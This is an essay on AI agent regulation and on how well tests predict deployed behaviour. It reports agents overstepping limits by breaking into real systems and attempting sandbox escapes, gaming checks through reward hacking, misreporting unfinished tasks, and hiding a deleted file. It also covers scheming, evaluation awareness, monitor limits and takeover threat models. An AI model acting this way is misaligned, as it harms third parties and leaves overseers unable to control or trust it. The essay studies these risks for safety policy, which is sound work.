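A stronger version of the argument is that some degrees of autonomy are too dangerous for anyone to grant. Mitchell and three colleagues, all working at Hugging Face well before the break-in, ranked AI systems by how much of a program's operation the model determines. The examples in the last column apply their scale to invoices.

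| Level | What the model determines | Example |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Simple processor | Nothing about what the program does next | The model summarises an invoice and the program files the summary |
| Router | Which fixed path the program follows | The model marks an invoice "routine" or "query", and the program sends it to one of two inboxes |
| Tool call | Which tool the program runs, and with what inputs | The model chooses the order database and writes the search |
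| Multi-step agent | Which steps to take, in what order, and when to stop | The model checks the order and the bank details, then requests payment |
| Fully autonomous agent | What new code the program runs | The model writes and runs its own program to collect bills from suppliers' websites |

They then collected claims about agents from industry surveys, case studies and news articles, sorted them under 14 values such as privacy and efficiency, and considered how rising autonomy affects each value. Some benefits grow, because a more autonomous agent needs less guidance and can do more kinds of work. Risks to safety, security and privacy grow too. They saw a particular danger at the top level, where an agent writes and runs new code and can open breaches that its developers never foresaw. At lower levels, developers control what code the agent can use and can, for example, block it from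 communicating with outsiders. They found "no clear benefit" in full autonomy and preferred semi-autonomous systems, in which people keep some control.

This review covered what people say about agents and gives reasons to expect a jump in risk at the top level. It did not measure how often agents at each level cause harm, so it does not show how large the jump is.

The paper proposing the ban defines full autonomy inconsistently. Its table puts any system that creates and runs new code at the top level, yet Osogami noted in 2025 that agents could already do this. Elsewhere, the paper defines full autonomy as writing and running code "beyond predefined constraints". Under this second definition, a coding agent confined to a sealed test computer is not fully autonomous, and the ban would only require every agent to have limits it cannot override, which many people who oppose a ban could accept.

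Adewumi, Alkhaled and colleagues (2025) define full autonomy differently in *AI Must not be Fully Autonomous*. They call a system fully autonomous if it is at the highest level of a three-level scale from 1990, meaning it develops its own objectives, and lacks responsible human oversight. *Defining AI Agents* (2026), a survey of definitions and tests, states that fully autonomous agents are not yet in operation. A law against "fully autonomous agents" could therefore prohibit ordinary programming assistants or no existing system, depending on which definition the legislature used.

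Feng and colleagues rank agents on five levels by the user's role. At the lowest level, the user does the work and asks the agent for help. At the second, the user works alongside the agent, and at the third, the user advises it. At the fourth, the user only approves certain steps or helps when the agent gets stuck. At the highest level, the user can watch the agent's logs and switch it off but cannot redirect it.

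The two scales can put the same systems in opposite orders. For example, an agent that writes a small program to add up invoices is fully autonomous in the table, but below the top of Feng and colleagues' scale if a clerk has to approve each run. An agent that writes no code and pays bills with a fixed tool is only a multi-step agent in the table, but it is at the top of Feng and colleagues' scale if nobody can step in except by shutting it down. The second agent can do a firm more harm, so a rule about writing code would restrict the less dangerous one.

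Feng and colleagues' main argument against a ban is that autonomy is a design choice, since even a very capable agent can be designed to consult its user before every action. They doubt that the highest level of autonomy is worth its risks in most cases, but think it may be justified in a closed environment, or where a user's interventions demonstrably make the results worse, perhaps because the material is too complex for the user to follow. Instead of a ban, they propose that an outside body test each agent and certify the highest level of autonomy at which it may operate with a given model, set of tools and environment. The certificate would need renewal if the developer added a tool.

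Because agents change after release, certificates would suit them better than a single approval would, but certificates could also give false comfort. Feng and colleagues point out that an agent needing one click of approval to start earning its own revenue is about as risky as one needing none. They leave open how to stop users from approving without looking.

Adewumi and colleagues answer six objections, including the claim that people are a bottleneck to progress. They reply that removing people makes them redundant and takes away their sense of value. That may be true, but it does not show that a slower process is safer. They accept autonomous AI with responsible human oversight but let developers in each field decide what form that oversight takes, so they offer no definite rule.

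### Agents that no test can clear

In *Regulating advanced artificial agents* (*Science*, 2024), Cohen, Kolt, Stuart Russell and two colleagues proposed the firmest limit. The paper concerns long-term planning agents, which are algorithms designed to prefer whichever plan they predict will best serve a goal over a long period.

The central example is an agent trained to maximise a reward that people control. People can withhold the reward, for instance when the agent misbehaves. A capable enough agent could therefore secure more reward by taking control of the reward itself and preventing anyone from interfering. Obeying people is a good strategy for such an agent only while it has no reliable way to bypass them.

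Testing an agent by giving it a real chance to escape human control risks losing control of it. A staged chance reveals little if the agent can recognise the test, since behaving well is how it gets released. *Governance frameworks should address the prospect of AI systems* (2024), a press summary of the paper, describes testing as "either dangerous or uninformative". The paper's lead author, Michael Cohen, told the Center for AI Policy in an interview that researchers could publish hundreds of papers showing that staged tests work on the best agents of the day, and that none of those results would apply to the first agent able to see through the tests.

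The paper recommended that governments forbid developers to build sufficiently capable agents of this type. It also proposed mandatory reporting and strict controls on the resources needed to build them. In its assessment, no 2024 system was dangerous enough to qualify.

This is a limit on development, and it fits poorly with the four-premise argument. Cohen and colleagues agree that release testing is not enough, but if they are right, a control that operates when the agent acts may not be enough either, because the agent could defeat it.

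Cohen told the Center for AI Policy that many academics dismiss the argument as speculation without finding fault with any step of it. His complaint is fair, but the argument applies only to systems that maximise reward over long periods, and he was unsure how far current ones did. He described the language models of 2024 as hybrids that got their strength mainly from imitating human text, with some fairly weak reward training on top. He would exempt systems that only imitate people, however capable. In *The loss of control of AI*, a March 2026 talk at the University of Maryland, he discussed how AI companies may be heading towards the dangerous type of system.

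It is also unclear where a ban would begin. Cohen suggested a threshold based on the computation used in training, though he called it crude. He was unsure whether the figure should be 10 to the power of twenty-something or thirty-something operations, a range so wide that the ban could cover almost every system or almost none. He accepted that any workable threshold would also stop harmless systems, but thought it too risky for governments to wait for a better one.

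Osogami shares the fear of long-term planning agents but objects to judging their capability by training computation, because an agent can get much of its planning ability from computation it does while running, after training. A limit on that later computation would be hard to apply, since an agent can store its results for another agent to use, making it unclear where one run ends. Osogami would instead limit how many steps an agent may take on its own. In the simplest version, a regulator allows sequences of T steps once experience has shown that sequences of T − 1 steps carry very little risk. With a limit of 100 steps, an agent on a 5,000-step task would have to stop for a person 49 times.

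The limit is easy to check, since an agent's program can count its own actions without anyone having to define every dangerous state. But the count treats all steps alike, and a single payment may do harm where a hundred database searches do none. The rule also assumes that an agent's behavior over short sequences is a guide to its behavior over longer ones. Osogami notes elsewhere in the same paper that an agent might behave well until a chosen date, and such an agent could presumably also behave well until step T.

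Cohen himself leaves some room for controls on action. He told the Center for AI Policy that how intelligent an agent must be to escape depends partly on the world around it, and that people could build a world in which escape requires more intelligence. He has also designed an agent that works with one person in a sealed room and is rewarded only for what happens before the door opens, so it gains nothing by influencing events outside. He conceded that such an agent could not interact with the economy at high frequency. In his 2026 talk, he said that all the solutions he discussed seem to make systems less capable. He concluded that countries will have to coordinate, because otherwise developers will compete by leaving out the safeguards.

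## The case for controls that begin before release

Controls on released agents do not cover a model that stays inside the company that built it. According to a chart Brinton discusses in *If it's not safe for the public*, most Anthropic employees could use an early version of the withheld Mythos model by late February 2026. The Hugging Face break-in happened during a developer's own evaluation.

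An agent used inside the company that developed it may also have fewer outsiders checking it. The invoice firm's bank and the model's developer can each check what the firm's agent does. When a developer uses an agent for its own research, one company trains the model, sets its permissions and controls the computers it works on. Some people therefore want rules that apply when a company first uses a model internally, or even when it starts training one.

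### What can go wrong before release

In *AI models can be dangerous before public deployment* (January 2025), METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, argued that a company can endanger the public merely by possessing a powerful model or using it in-house. Most product testing addresses a different risk. Crash tests for cars, choking tests for toys and trials of medical devices mainly protect the people who use the product, and a toy poses no choking risk while it is still in the warehouse.

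METR named three dangers. A thief could copy the model's weights, the numbers learned in training that make up the model, and use it to do harm. Employees could misuse the model, for ideological or practical reasons, without anyone outside knowing. An agent could pursue goals nobody gave it. It might sabotage research, copy its own weights to outside computers, or recruit human supporters by persuasion or coercion. METR thought some of this could begin during training.

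Unlike the other two dangers, theft remains possible after the model is switched off. A company that stops using a model internally stops its employees from misusing it, but a thief can still take the stored weights. METR therefore considered training a model much less reversible than using it.

METR recommended that developers test for dangerous abilities earlier, at the latest before widespread internal use. It said they should also forecast what a planned model will be able to do, and avoid building one that their safeguards cannot handle. It wanted them to secure the weights of existing models before developing more powerful ones, and to monitor how employees and agents use the models. It also wanted companies to publish how they make these decisions and to protect whistleblowers much better. METR still thought release testing was probably necessary, since it can prevent many harms by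 outside users.

Much of METR's complaint is about timing. Scale AI's chemistry questions, for example, would be just as informative if a company ran them before giving its engineers a model instead of waiting until just before public release. Testing earlier would give the company a chance to limit internal use of a dangerous model. But no test can come early enough to prevent trouble during training, because a model has to exist before anyone can test it, and testing does not prevent theft of the model at any stage. Addressing those dangers requires security and monitoring, or a decision not to train the model.

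### Models that may never be released

METR focused mostly on the period before release. *AI Behind Closed Doors* (Stix, Pistillo and colleagues, 2025), a report from the evaluation group Apollo Research, considered models that might never be released.

AI companies will probably have strong reasons to keep their best models to themselves. AI researchers are among their scarcest and most valuable workers. A model that can do these researchers' work helps a company build a better model, which does the work better still, so the leader's advantage grows. Selling access to that model would give rivals the same help. Some models might therefore be used only inside the company, and a rule that takes effect at release would never apply to them.

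In April 2025, the claim that AI companies use their best models internally before releasing them was largely a prediction. Stix and colleagues cited early signs, such as Google's use of AI to write more than a quarter of its new code, but acknowledged that outsiders knew little about internal use. There is now better evidence of a gap between internal and public models. Brinton used METR's chart of a capability index to calculate that Anthropic's internal models were on average about five points ahead of its public ones between late February and late September 2026. This supports the claim, but it does not show that companies will keep their best models internal permanently.

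Stix and colleagues focused on two scenarios. In the first, a company automates its research with a "scheming" model, one that covertly and strategically pursues goals its developers did not intend. The model might replace the people who do safety research. As the company hands over more of the work, the model gains access to more resources, and nobody detects what it is doing.

In the second scenario, AI speeds up AI research so much that one company gains enormous economic and political power before the public or the government notices, and democratic institutions suffer. This could happen even if every agent did exactly what the company wanted, so controls on the agents' actions would not prevent it. Prevention would require someone outside the company to know what it had built.

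Their five recommendations match these scenarios fairly well. Companies should test for scheming before internal use and add suitable controls to guard against a scheming model. They should also decide who may use each system and for what, applying the rule of least privilege to their own staff by giving wider access only to those who need it. An oversight board and a separate internal team would supervise these decisions. To guard against a hidden build-up of power, companies should tell selected parties, including relevant government agencies, what their internal systems can do. Finally, they should prepare emergency plans with governments in case the other measures fail.

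Stix and colleagues addressed all this to the companies, and suggested that a government might offer energy or better security in exchange for information. That could work for a company that needs electricity more than secrecy, but it would protect much less against a company whose leaders want the power described in the second scenario, because they could refuse.

A similar conclusion has come from outside the AI safety organisations, in an October 2026 expert brief from the Brennan Center for Justice, a law and policy institute concerned with democracy and the courts. Toh's *The Conversation We Need to Have About Regulating AI* argues that safeguards must cover risky uses of advanced models behind closed doors as well as public releases.

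### From internal use to the pace of development

Better supervision inside companies may not be enough if models improve faster than people learn to supervise them. In July 2026, 1,171 employees of frontier AI companies signed *Pacing the Frontier* (2026), a statement warning that automated AI research could produce systems beyond people's ability to understand or control. They asked the US government to support an international effort to develop the tools needed to pace that research, but did not specify a pace. According to Mowshowitz in *The Pacing of the Frontier*, one signatory, the policy writer Dean Ball, had in mind a temporary slowdown to a rate still much faster than the current one.

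In September, Anthropic's chief executive went further. In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Amodei (2026) called on AI companies to make their models more capable at a slower rate. One reason he gave was that AI had been advancing much faster since roughly that summer, mainly because it was helping to build its successors (recursive self-improvement). He also feared that agents as badly behaved as those in the Hugging Face break-in, but more capable, could take over much of the internet within 6 to 12 months.

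His plan had three steps:

1. Each frontier company gives a team of outside evaluators continuing access like an employee's. They check its safety practices, report incidents and examine how it trains models as well as the finished models.
2. Companies in democratic countries agree on common safety standards and on limits to the rate of unchecked progress, with government help where the law makes this difficult.
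3. Democratic governments try to coordinate with authoritarian ones, while taking seriously how hard it is to verify compliance.

Anthropic immediately committed itself to the evaluators. Amodei said pacing meant taking enough time to align and safeguard a model and have outsiders confirm the result, rather than halting training. He thought a slowdown would have made little sense in 2023, when models were too weak to act coherently as agents and researchers could learn little from them about dangerous ones. He argued that researchers can learn a great deal from current models, so an extra year or two could greatly reduce the risk.

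White reports in *AI leaders support call to slow pace of frontier development* that Sam Altman of OpenAI, Elon Musk of xAI and Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind supported the proposal. Altman promised that OpenAI would also admit evaluators. Microsoft's Satya Nadella supported independent evaluation, but he also wanted to spread AI's benefits faster and said a handful of organisations must not control the process. A Chinese foreign ministry spokesman accused US organisations of "fearmongering". Parekh (2026) recounts in *AI* that Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, dissented and that Washington called the plan a hoax. Stuart Russell wanted certification instead.

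On November 30, Amodei (2026) turned the plan into an outline for legislation in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, proposing five principles, including the embedded evaluators. The others would change when regulation begins. Companies would have to assess the risks every time they started developing a model or using one internally, according to Deutscher (2026), in *Dario Amodei outlines AI policy suggestions, Anthropic’s internal safety efforts*. A federal agency or a licensed outside body would test and audit them. Parekh adds that these tests could lead to a block on internal training as well as on release. The government would also stop models from passing certain capability levels without matching improvements in safety and security.

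The remaining principle is a speed limit on recursive self-improvement. After training a significantly more capable model, a company would have to wait before using it to improve future ones. Amodei suggested 60 to 90 days at first. As an experiment, Anthropic has adopted a 14-day wait, during which it may still use the model for safety and security work.

In *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier*, the mathematician Olle Häggström (2026) considers Anthropic's voluntary 14-day wait far too short. He supposes that six more generations of models will pass before AI escapes human control, so a 14-day wait for each would delay that moment by 84 days. The waits of 60 to 90 days that Amodei proposed for the law would delay it by 360 to 540 days, roughly the lower half of the "extra year or two" he wanted in September. Even that estimate is generous, because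 a company could use older models to keep improving its next one while it waited. Anthropic's voluntary wait is therefore better understood as a trial of the rule than as a serious delay.

Häggström wants Anthropic to stop, whatever its competitors do. Amodei considers stopping infeasible and undesirable because he believes that authoritarian states might build powerful AI first, that the benefits are great, and that safe development is possible. A company that stopped alone would certainly end its own contribution to the danger, but whether it would delay the danger depends on how quickly its competitors could catch up. Amodei says the leading US companies are rarely more than a few months apart.

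### The cost to research

The most obvious objection to pacing is that it delays useful work. Amodei himself believes that AI could cure most major diseases within 5 to 10 years, and he lost his father to a disease that became curable a few years later. Anthropic also postponed the first main stage of training its next model from November to January, and he called a six-week delay "very substantial" in such a close commercial race, according to Lotz (2026) in *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay*.

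The Straits Times' *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put ‘speed limit’ on AI* (2026) reports that Anthropic used part of the delay to move staff to security and monitoring, and that it found and fixed more than 18,000 security issues in its own systems. This suggests the delay was useful, though the total does not show how many of the issues were serious. The company might have found many of them without a delay if it had assigned the staff earlier.

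Some rules would also disrupt research much more than others. An assessment before internal use might take days and leave the research unchanged. Brinton proposes a stricter rule that would let companies do internal research only with models they have already released to the public. Outsiders could then see the most capable models, and Brinton thinks the companies would keep their revenue and the United States would keep its lead over China. But the rule would give companies a strong reason to release new models early so they could use them for research, and releasing a model like Mythos early could be worse than keeping it internal.

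### Trade secrets and outside verification

Rules on internal work require a company to show outsiders things it would rather hide from competitors and thieves. METR accepts that openness sometimes conflicts with security. It compares a dangerous ability in a model to a newly discovered software flaw, which a responsible researcher reports without immediately announcing it to everyone. A company can publish its rules for internal use but tell only selected people what its models can do.

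Evaluators with access to a company's offices can see more than the public, but the public then has to trust them. In *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, Karpf (2026) doubts that it should trust them. Amodei had compared his evaluators to the supervisors who work inside banks. Karpf replied that the government requires bank supervisors and can impose heavy fines, while Anthropic's evaluators would be there by invitation. They would also work beside people with similar skills and much higher pay. He cites advertisements for entry-level jobs at Anthropic at around $400,000 a year, and expects an evaluator earning a fifth of that to apply for one eventually. He compares the arrangement to Arthur Andersen's auditing of Enron before Enron collapsed.

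The first results are mixed. In November METR published *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026*, which used internal data and found that the company's models were improving about twice as fast as before. METR also said that Anthropic's August risk report had understated the acceleration, so access did not prevent criticism of the company. However, Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative, saying it could help other developers move faster, so readers could not check much of METR's reasoning. Companies can also withhold voluntary access. White reported that Anthropic had decided not to submit its Mythos 5.1 model to the UK's AI Security Institute for testing.

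Amodei's November outline addresses part of Karpf's criticism, since the law would require audits and the government could act on the results. It does less about evaluators' pay. The government could fund evaluators through a compulsory levy on the companies, so that no company chose or paid its own, but the evaluators could still leave for better-paid jobs at the companies they had inspected.

An inspector also needs to know when a duty begins. Release is a fairly clear event, but internal use can start with three engineers trying out a half-trained model. METR's chart dates each internal model from when most Anthropic employees could use it. A law that used the same starting point would let a company give a model to 40% of its staff, perhaps including all its researchers, before any duty applied. Starting the duty at the first use by any employee or agent would close that gap, but would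 require checks on many early versions that the company soon discards.

### Licensing research

Critics of rules on internal work also worry that a government would decide what research a company may do, but that depends on the rule. METR asked companies to test earlier, protect their weights and disclose their policies, none of which requires government permission. A waiting period restricts one use of a finished model. Amodei's proposal to block training past certain thresholds is effectively licensing, at least for the companies it covers.

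*Why we should regulate AI before development*, by David Janků of the Centre for Future Generations, makes the broadest demand, that states define which systems are too risky to build and require safety guarantees before development starts. He cites the proposed ban on long-term planning agents as an example. He argues that some dangerous abilities appear only in use, that a capable model might hide them during a test, and that a developer can lose control of a model it never meant to release. These are good reasons to distrust a late test, but they also make an early guarantee harder to give, because before training the developer has no model to examine and must rely on forecasts. Regulators who applied the requirement strictly would often have to refuse permission to build.

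The usual reply is that such rules would affect few researchers. According to Parekh, Amodei's framework applies only to companies at or near the frontier. Stix and colleagues limited their recommendations to highly advanced systems with broad abilities so as not to hinder other innovation. University laboratories and small firms would be exempt for now, but a fixed threshold would begin to cover them if the cost of building a capable model fell.

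Narrow rules also leave a few companies with great influence over their own regulation. Karpf accepts that Amodei is sincere but argues that Amodei's proposals all favour Anthropic, which was already doing much of what he wanted the government to require of everyone. However, according to Mowshowitz (2026), in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, Amodei wants states to remain free in most areas to pass stricter laws than the federal one, and he does not want compliance to shield companies from lawsuits. A company seeking protection might want the opposite on both points. Mowshowitz agrees with Amodei on both but judges Anthropic's safety standards woefully inadequate.

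In *Let The People Set The Pace Of Frontier AI*, the political theorist Hélène Landemore (2026) proposes taking the decision away from companies and national governments and giving it to a citizens' assembly that is independent of both and represents humanity's diversity. Such an assembly would have less reason than a company to favour speed, but it would still need people inside the companies to tell it what they were building.

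## How well tests predict behaviour after release

Stuart Russell's plan to certify AI systems as governments certify aircraft can work only if pre-release evidence predicts what a system does afterwards. Narayanan and Kapoor doubt that tests of a model can predict much, because so much of the harm depends on where people use it. Some of this disagreement is about arithmetic and is easy to settle.

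### Rare failures

A developer needs about 3,000 clean runs to rule out a failure rate of one in 1,000 with 95% confidence. If an agent fails on each independent run with probability p, the chance of n clean runs is (1 − p)^n. Setting this chance to 5% and solving for p gives a 95% upper bound on the failure rate of about 3/n, because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is about −3. Statisticians call this the rule of three.

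If customers run an agent a million times after 3,000 clean tests, the bound still allows 1,000 failures. In general, n clean tests followed by N real runs allow up to 3N/n failures, so a developer needs three times as many tests as real runs to keep that number to one. Nobody can run that many tests on a popular agent. A clean record can therefore show that a failure is uncommon without ruling it out.

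Real failures can be much rarer than one in 1,000. In July 2026 Anthropic reviewed 141,006 runs of cybersecurity tests in which its Claude models might have reached the internet. *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) reports that in six of those runs, about one in 23,500, a model had broken into a real organisation's systems. At that rate, a developer would need roughly 70,000 runs for a 95% chance of seeing at least one break-in, and a test of 3,000 runs would miss the problem 88% of the time.

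These figures are rough. Four of the six runs were repeats of one exercise and hit the same organisation. If they count as a single event, the rate falls to one in 47,000 and the number of runs needed doubles to about 141,000. With only three events, the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from one in 16,000 to one in 230,000.

The estimated failure rate depends even more on which runs are counted. In a later assessment, Anthropic reported a seventh run, from transcripts its first search had missed. It then scanned about 481 million transcripts from many kinds of testing and training and found nothing else as severe. Seven in 481 million is about one in 69 million. Neither that figure nor one in 23,500 is the failure rate of a released product, because the models were told to break into something, which few customers ask for, and ran without the safeguards Anthropic adds at release.

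### Finding the right situation

The rate of a failure is how often the situation that leads to it arises, multiplied by how often the agent fails in that situation. Break-ins were rare in Anthropic's records mostly because the situation that led to them was rare. A model had to be looking for hidden text on a simulated computer, fail to find it there, and have an internet connection despite being told in its instructions that it had none.

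When Anthropic rebuilt that situation with a simulated internet, its model Mythos 5 took at least one severely harmful action, such as planting malicious software or breaking into an outsider's system, in 82% of 150 runs. At that rate, two runs would give a 97% chance of seeing the problem, while 70,000 runs are needed when the situation comes up only by chance.

But a test can only cover a situation that somebody has thought of. Anthropic's audits before release had given no warning of misbehaviour this severe. The company had never set a cybersecurity exercise that mixed signs of simulation with signs of reality and could not be solved within the permitted area. It would probably have learned little from running the old exercises more times.

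The rebuilt test measures only how often a model fails once the situation arises. It probably overstates that rate, because the AI auditor that ran the test tried to draw out bad behaviour. Anthropic does not know how often customers give agents impossible tasks or unclear permissions, so it cannot use the 82% figure to forecast behaviour in real use.

Results from one situation also transfer poorly to another. Anthropic built a second test from ordinary programming jobs that an agent could finish only by probing or breaking out of its sandbox, the sealed environment in which it runs. The two tests put the models in very different orders:

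| Claude model | Severely harmful action in the rebuilt break-in test | Attempt to leave the sandbox |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Sonnet 4.6 | 27% | 70% |
| Mythos 5 | 82% | 59% |
| Sonnet 5 | 12% | 26% |
| Opus 5 | 31% | 15% |
| Mythos 5.1 | 33% | 0% |

Mythos 5.1 behaved almost perfectly in the sandbox test, while Sonnet 4.6 tried to leave the sandbox more often than any other model. In the break-in test, however, Mythos 5.1 did slightly worse than Sonnet 4.6. A developer who ran only one of these tests would therefore have judged Mythos 5.1 very differently depending on which one they chose.

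Results were also uneven when Anthropic replayed the real incidents. It stopped each transcript just before a harmful step and let a different model choose what to do next. Opus 5 declined to proceed every time in one incident, about half the time in another and almost never in the third. Anthropic cautions that these replays put a model in the middle of another model's work and let it take only one turn. Still, the three incidents were fairly similar, since all were cybersecurity exercises that had reached the internet. If results vary this much among them, a good score in a cybersecurity exercise is weak evidence of how an agent will behave when it pays invoices.

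### Evaluation awareness

A model may also behave differently in a test because it can distinguish tests from real use, an ability called evaluation awareness. Most discussion of this ability, including the argument behind Cohen and his colleagues' proposed ban, concerns models that behave better in tests than after release, which would make test results too favourable.

The best evidence from 2026 points in the other direction. In every run of the rebuilt break-in test where a model did severe harm, the model described something about the situation as fake in its written reasoning. Mythos 5 treated the whole environment as simulated in 76% of the cases where it did harm. In the other 24%, it accepted that the computers were real but treated the people and companies it met as bots or actors. Opus 5 and Mythos 5.1 likewise did severe harm only after stating, correctly, that the environment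 was a simulation.

Taken at face value, this suggests that the test overstates the danger, because the newer models might hold back once they recognised real victims. But that restraint would prevent harm only if the models could tell real systems from simulated ones. In the original incident, Mythos 5 also described its surroundings as a simulation while it was on the real internet, and it did real damage there.

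It is also unclear how far such statements show what drives a model's actions. In July Anthropic accepted the models' stated reasons, but it later wrote that it should have been more careful. To test them, it edited the evidence at points in the Mythos 5 transcript and let the model continue from there. Stronger evidence that the situation was real made the model more likely to mention possible harm, but did not meaningfully change what it did unless the evidence was unambiguous, in which case it stopped. Fresh copies of Mythos 5 that saw the same evidence piece by piece, without the preceding work, were much more likely to identify it as real. Anthropic concluded that the model had been interpreting evidence in whatever way allowed the task to continue.

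Signs that the target was real hardly affected an older model, Opus 4.7. In its incident, it had recognised that its target was a real company but treated the company as part of the exercise. When Anthropic replayed parts of that run unchanged, the model went on engaging with the company's system about 69% of the time. Adding a registration record that showed the business was several years old reduced this only to 67%. A notice on the company's system forbidding access reduced it to 23%, nearly all of which was reading without changing anything, and a forceful instruction from the user reduced it to zero. For this model, a test that varied the wording of its permissions would have predicted far more than one that looked more real, but an operator usually writes that wording after release.

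Developers can try to make tests harder for models to recognise, but this is difficult. Anthropic uses a language model to write the supposedly human messages in its tests, and acknowledges that they can read that way. Connecting a test to real systems would make it more convincing, but could cause the kind of incident that testing is supposed to prevent. Anthropic calls it "an open research problem" to build tests that give a representative picture of a model in use.

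### A live laboratory

Researchers can also learn about real use by giving agents real tools and watching what they do. For *Agents of Chaos* (2026), twenty AI researchers spent two weeks interacting with agents, sometimes as friendly users and sometimes as attackers. The agents had lasting memory, email accounts, access to the chat service Discord, file storage and the ability to run commands on a computer. The study documents eleven failures. Agents obeyed people who did not own them, disclosed sensitive information, took destructive actions on their own systems and passed unsafe habits to one another.

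*Governing What You Cannot Observe* (Marín and Chaudhary, 2026) describes two of the failures in more detail. In one, a loop consumed computing resources for nine days. In the other, an agent disclosed 124 email records in response to an unauthorised request. A release test lasting a few hours could have caught the disclosure but would have shown only the beginning of the loop.

In several of the laboratory's cases, an agent reported that it had finished a task when the state of the system showed that it had not. This is a serious problem for anyone who judges an agent by its reports. If the invoice agent reports that it has paid the paper supplier but the bank has refused the payment, the firm may learn the truth only when the supplier complains.

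The study shows that such failures can happen when agents have memory and tools and interact with several people. It cannot show how often they happen, because its eleven cases were selected from two weeks in which researchers were looking for problems. It also does not compare the agents' conduct with what earlier tests of the same models had predicted. It therefore supports including such conditions in release tests more strongly than it supports the claim that release tests fail.

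Marín and Chaudhary argue that an agent can keep the permissions it was given and still become unsafe as its behaviour drifts. They cite Rath's simulation of 847 workflows, in which task success fell by 42%. The decline typically began after 73 interactions, and in three-quarters of cases after at least 52, so a test of 50 interactions would usually have missed it. The exact numbers deserve little weight, because the workflows were simulated and Marín and Chaudhary have not yet measured how well their own remedy works. The concern about short tests is still reasonable, given how long agents now work.

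### The Gray Swan tracker

Tests are much better at comparing models than at predicting how often a model will fail. The security company Gray Swan launched its public *Frontier Hazard Tracker* on December 1, 2026, with 17 sets of tests. One set measures reward hacking, in which an agent finds a shortcut that satisfies the check on a task without doing what the task was for. The score is the share of runs in which an agent cheated, averaged over 25 scenarios. The tracker covers 20 models so far.

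The scenarios are meant to be ordinary work. Faisal (2026), in *OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals*, describes one in which an agent had to free up space in storage that several teams shared. It deleted a 9,100-megabyte file that another team was still using, then finished without reporting this. The scenarios run in 11 environments, and Gray Swan repeats each variant five times. The results include:

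| Model | Share of runs with cheating |
| --- | --- |
| GPT-6.2 Astra (OpenAI) | 0.8% |
| GPT-6.2 Sol (OpenAI) | 1.1% |
| Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Opus 5.5 (Anthropic) | 4.1% each |
| Gemini 4 Neon (Google) | 8.0% |
| Claude Opus 5 (Anthropic) | 14.1% |
| Gemini 4 Hydrogen (Google) | 18.6% |
| Grok 4.7 (xAI) | 50.9% |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash (Google) | 62.8% |

The four open-weight models scored between 16.6% and 44.1%.

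The gap between the top and bottom of this table is far too large to be chance. A firm choosing an agent would be right to prefer a model that cheats in 1% of these runs to one that cheats in half of them, even if neither rate holds in the firm's own use. Rates can also change a lot between versions. Google's newer Neon cheated about an eighth as often as Gemini 3.8 Flash, so a firm that tested one version knows rather little about its replacement.

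Smaller differences between models' scores are weaker evidence that the models really differ. According to Faisal, the plausible range for Claude Opus 5.5 is 1.2% to 7.8%, which nearly reaches Gemini 4 Neon's score. More repeats would narrow such ranges only up to a point, because repeating a scenario gives no information about scenarios that Gray Swan did not write. If a model cheated in none of the 25 scenarios, it could still cheat in up to about 12% of all comparable ones, according to the rule of three applied to scenarios instead of runs. This estimate also assumes that the 25 are a random sample of the work agents really do, and nobody has a list of that work to sample from.

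Gray Swan keeps its test items private so that developers cannot train on them, but this prevents outsiders from judging how closely the scenarios resemble a particular job. AI developers are also among the customers for its private evaluations, but it funds the public tests itself and has written rules on conflicts of interest.

A low score for cheating also does not predict how a model will handle other risks. Google's newest models were among the most resistant to indirect prompt injection. That result may matter more than the cheating score for the invoice agent, which opens mail from strangers.

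Attack scores are easy to misread because attackers can try again. In the November round of Gray Swan's public competition, people made 5.7 million attempts to break the safeguards of 26 models, and 2.8% succeeded. If attempts were independent, about 25 of them would give an even chance of at least one success. Against the most resistant model, whose safeguards failed in 0.3% of attempts, it would take about 230, and a fraudster can easily send that many emails. Real attempts are not independent, since attackers learn from failure.

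### Detecting failures

All these rates include only the failures that were noticed. To count how often models cheated in its cybersecurity tests, UK AISI, the British government's AI Security Institute, had another language model read the full record of each run. It tuned this monitor to reduce false alarms and checked it against examples that people had identified. Because the monitor may still miss cases, the institute treats its figures as lower bounds. NIST gives a similar warning about its own review of cheating. People confirmed each reported case, but they could not rule out that the software had missed others.

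Asking the agent about its conduct afterwards does not help much. All five leading models in the British tests cheated, and when asked about it, they called their conduct wrong less than half the time, according to The Next Web's *Every frontier AI model the UK tested for cheating cheated*.

One solution is to plant opportunities to cheat in the tests. *Hack-Verifiable Terminal Bench* (Efroni, 2026) does this in programming tasks, so that software can detect, without a human or AI judge, when an agent uses a planted cheat. The resulting count is reliable for those cheats but could miss shortcuts that an agent invents itself.

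Undetected cheating can distort tests of an agent's ability as well as tests of its behaviour. NIST describes agents that solve a task by finding information that would not be available in the real setting. A developer that counts such a run as a success will overestimate the agent's ability.

Reward Hacking in the Wild's *Your AIs don't do what you want. This is really bad* has collected 3,607 public posts, mostly from sites for programmers, that report agents misbehaving in real use. Nobody has verified the reports or knows how many runs they came from. Reported failures would be about one in 277 runs if there were a million runs, but one in 277,000 if there were a billion, so the collection can't confirm or refute any test's prediction.

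The reports are more useful as a guide to what tests should cover. An AI classifier sorted them, some into more than one category, and put 43.4% under overeagerness, 17.2% under destructive actions and only 6.0% under reward hacking. People may notice and report some problems more than others, but a developer could still reasonably add more test tasks in which the agent might do too much. The classifier rated 121 of the reports severe, meaning irreversible or critical harm, and those would be a sensible place to start.

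### Making tests more predictive

Developers can turn each incident into a test for later models, and Anthropic has done so with its own incidents and the OpenAI agents' break-in at Hugging Face. In a simplified copy of the break-in, none of Anthropic's production models attacked the simulated company. A version of Opus 4.8 that researchers had deliberately trained to exploit flaws in its tasks attacked it in 38% of runs. Developers can therefore use the test to identify a badly trained model before release, but it will not reveal a failure that nobody has seen or imagined. Anthropic expects that other gaps remain.

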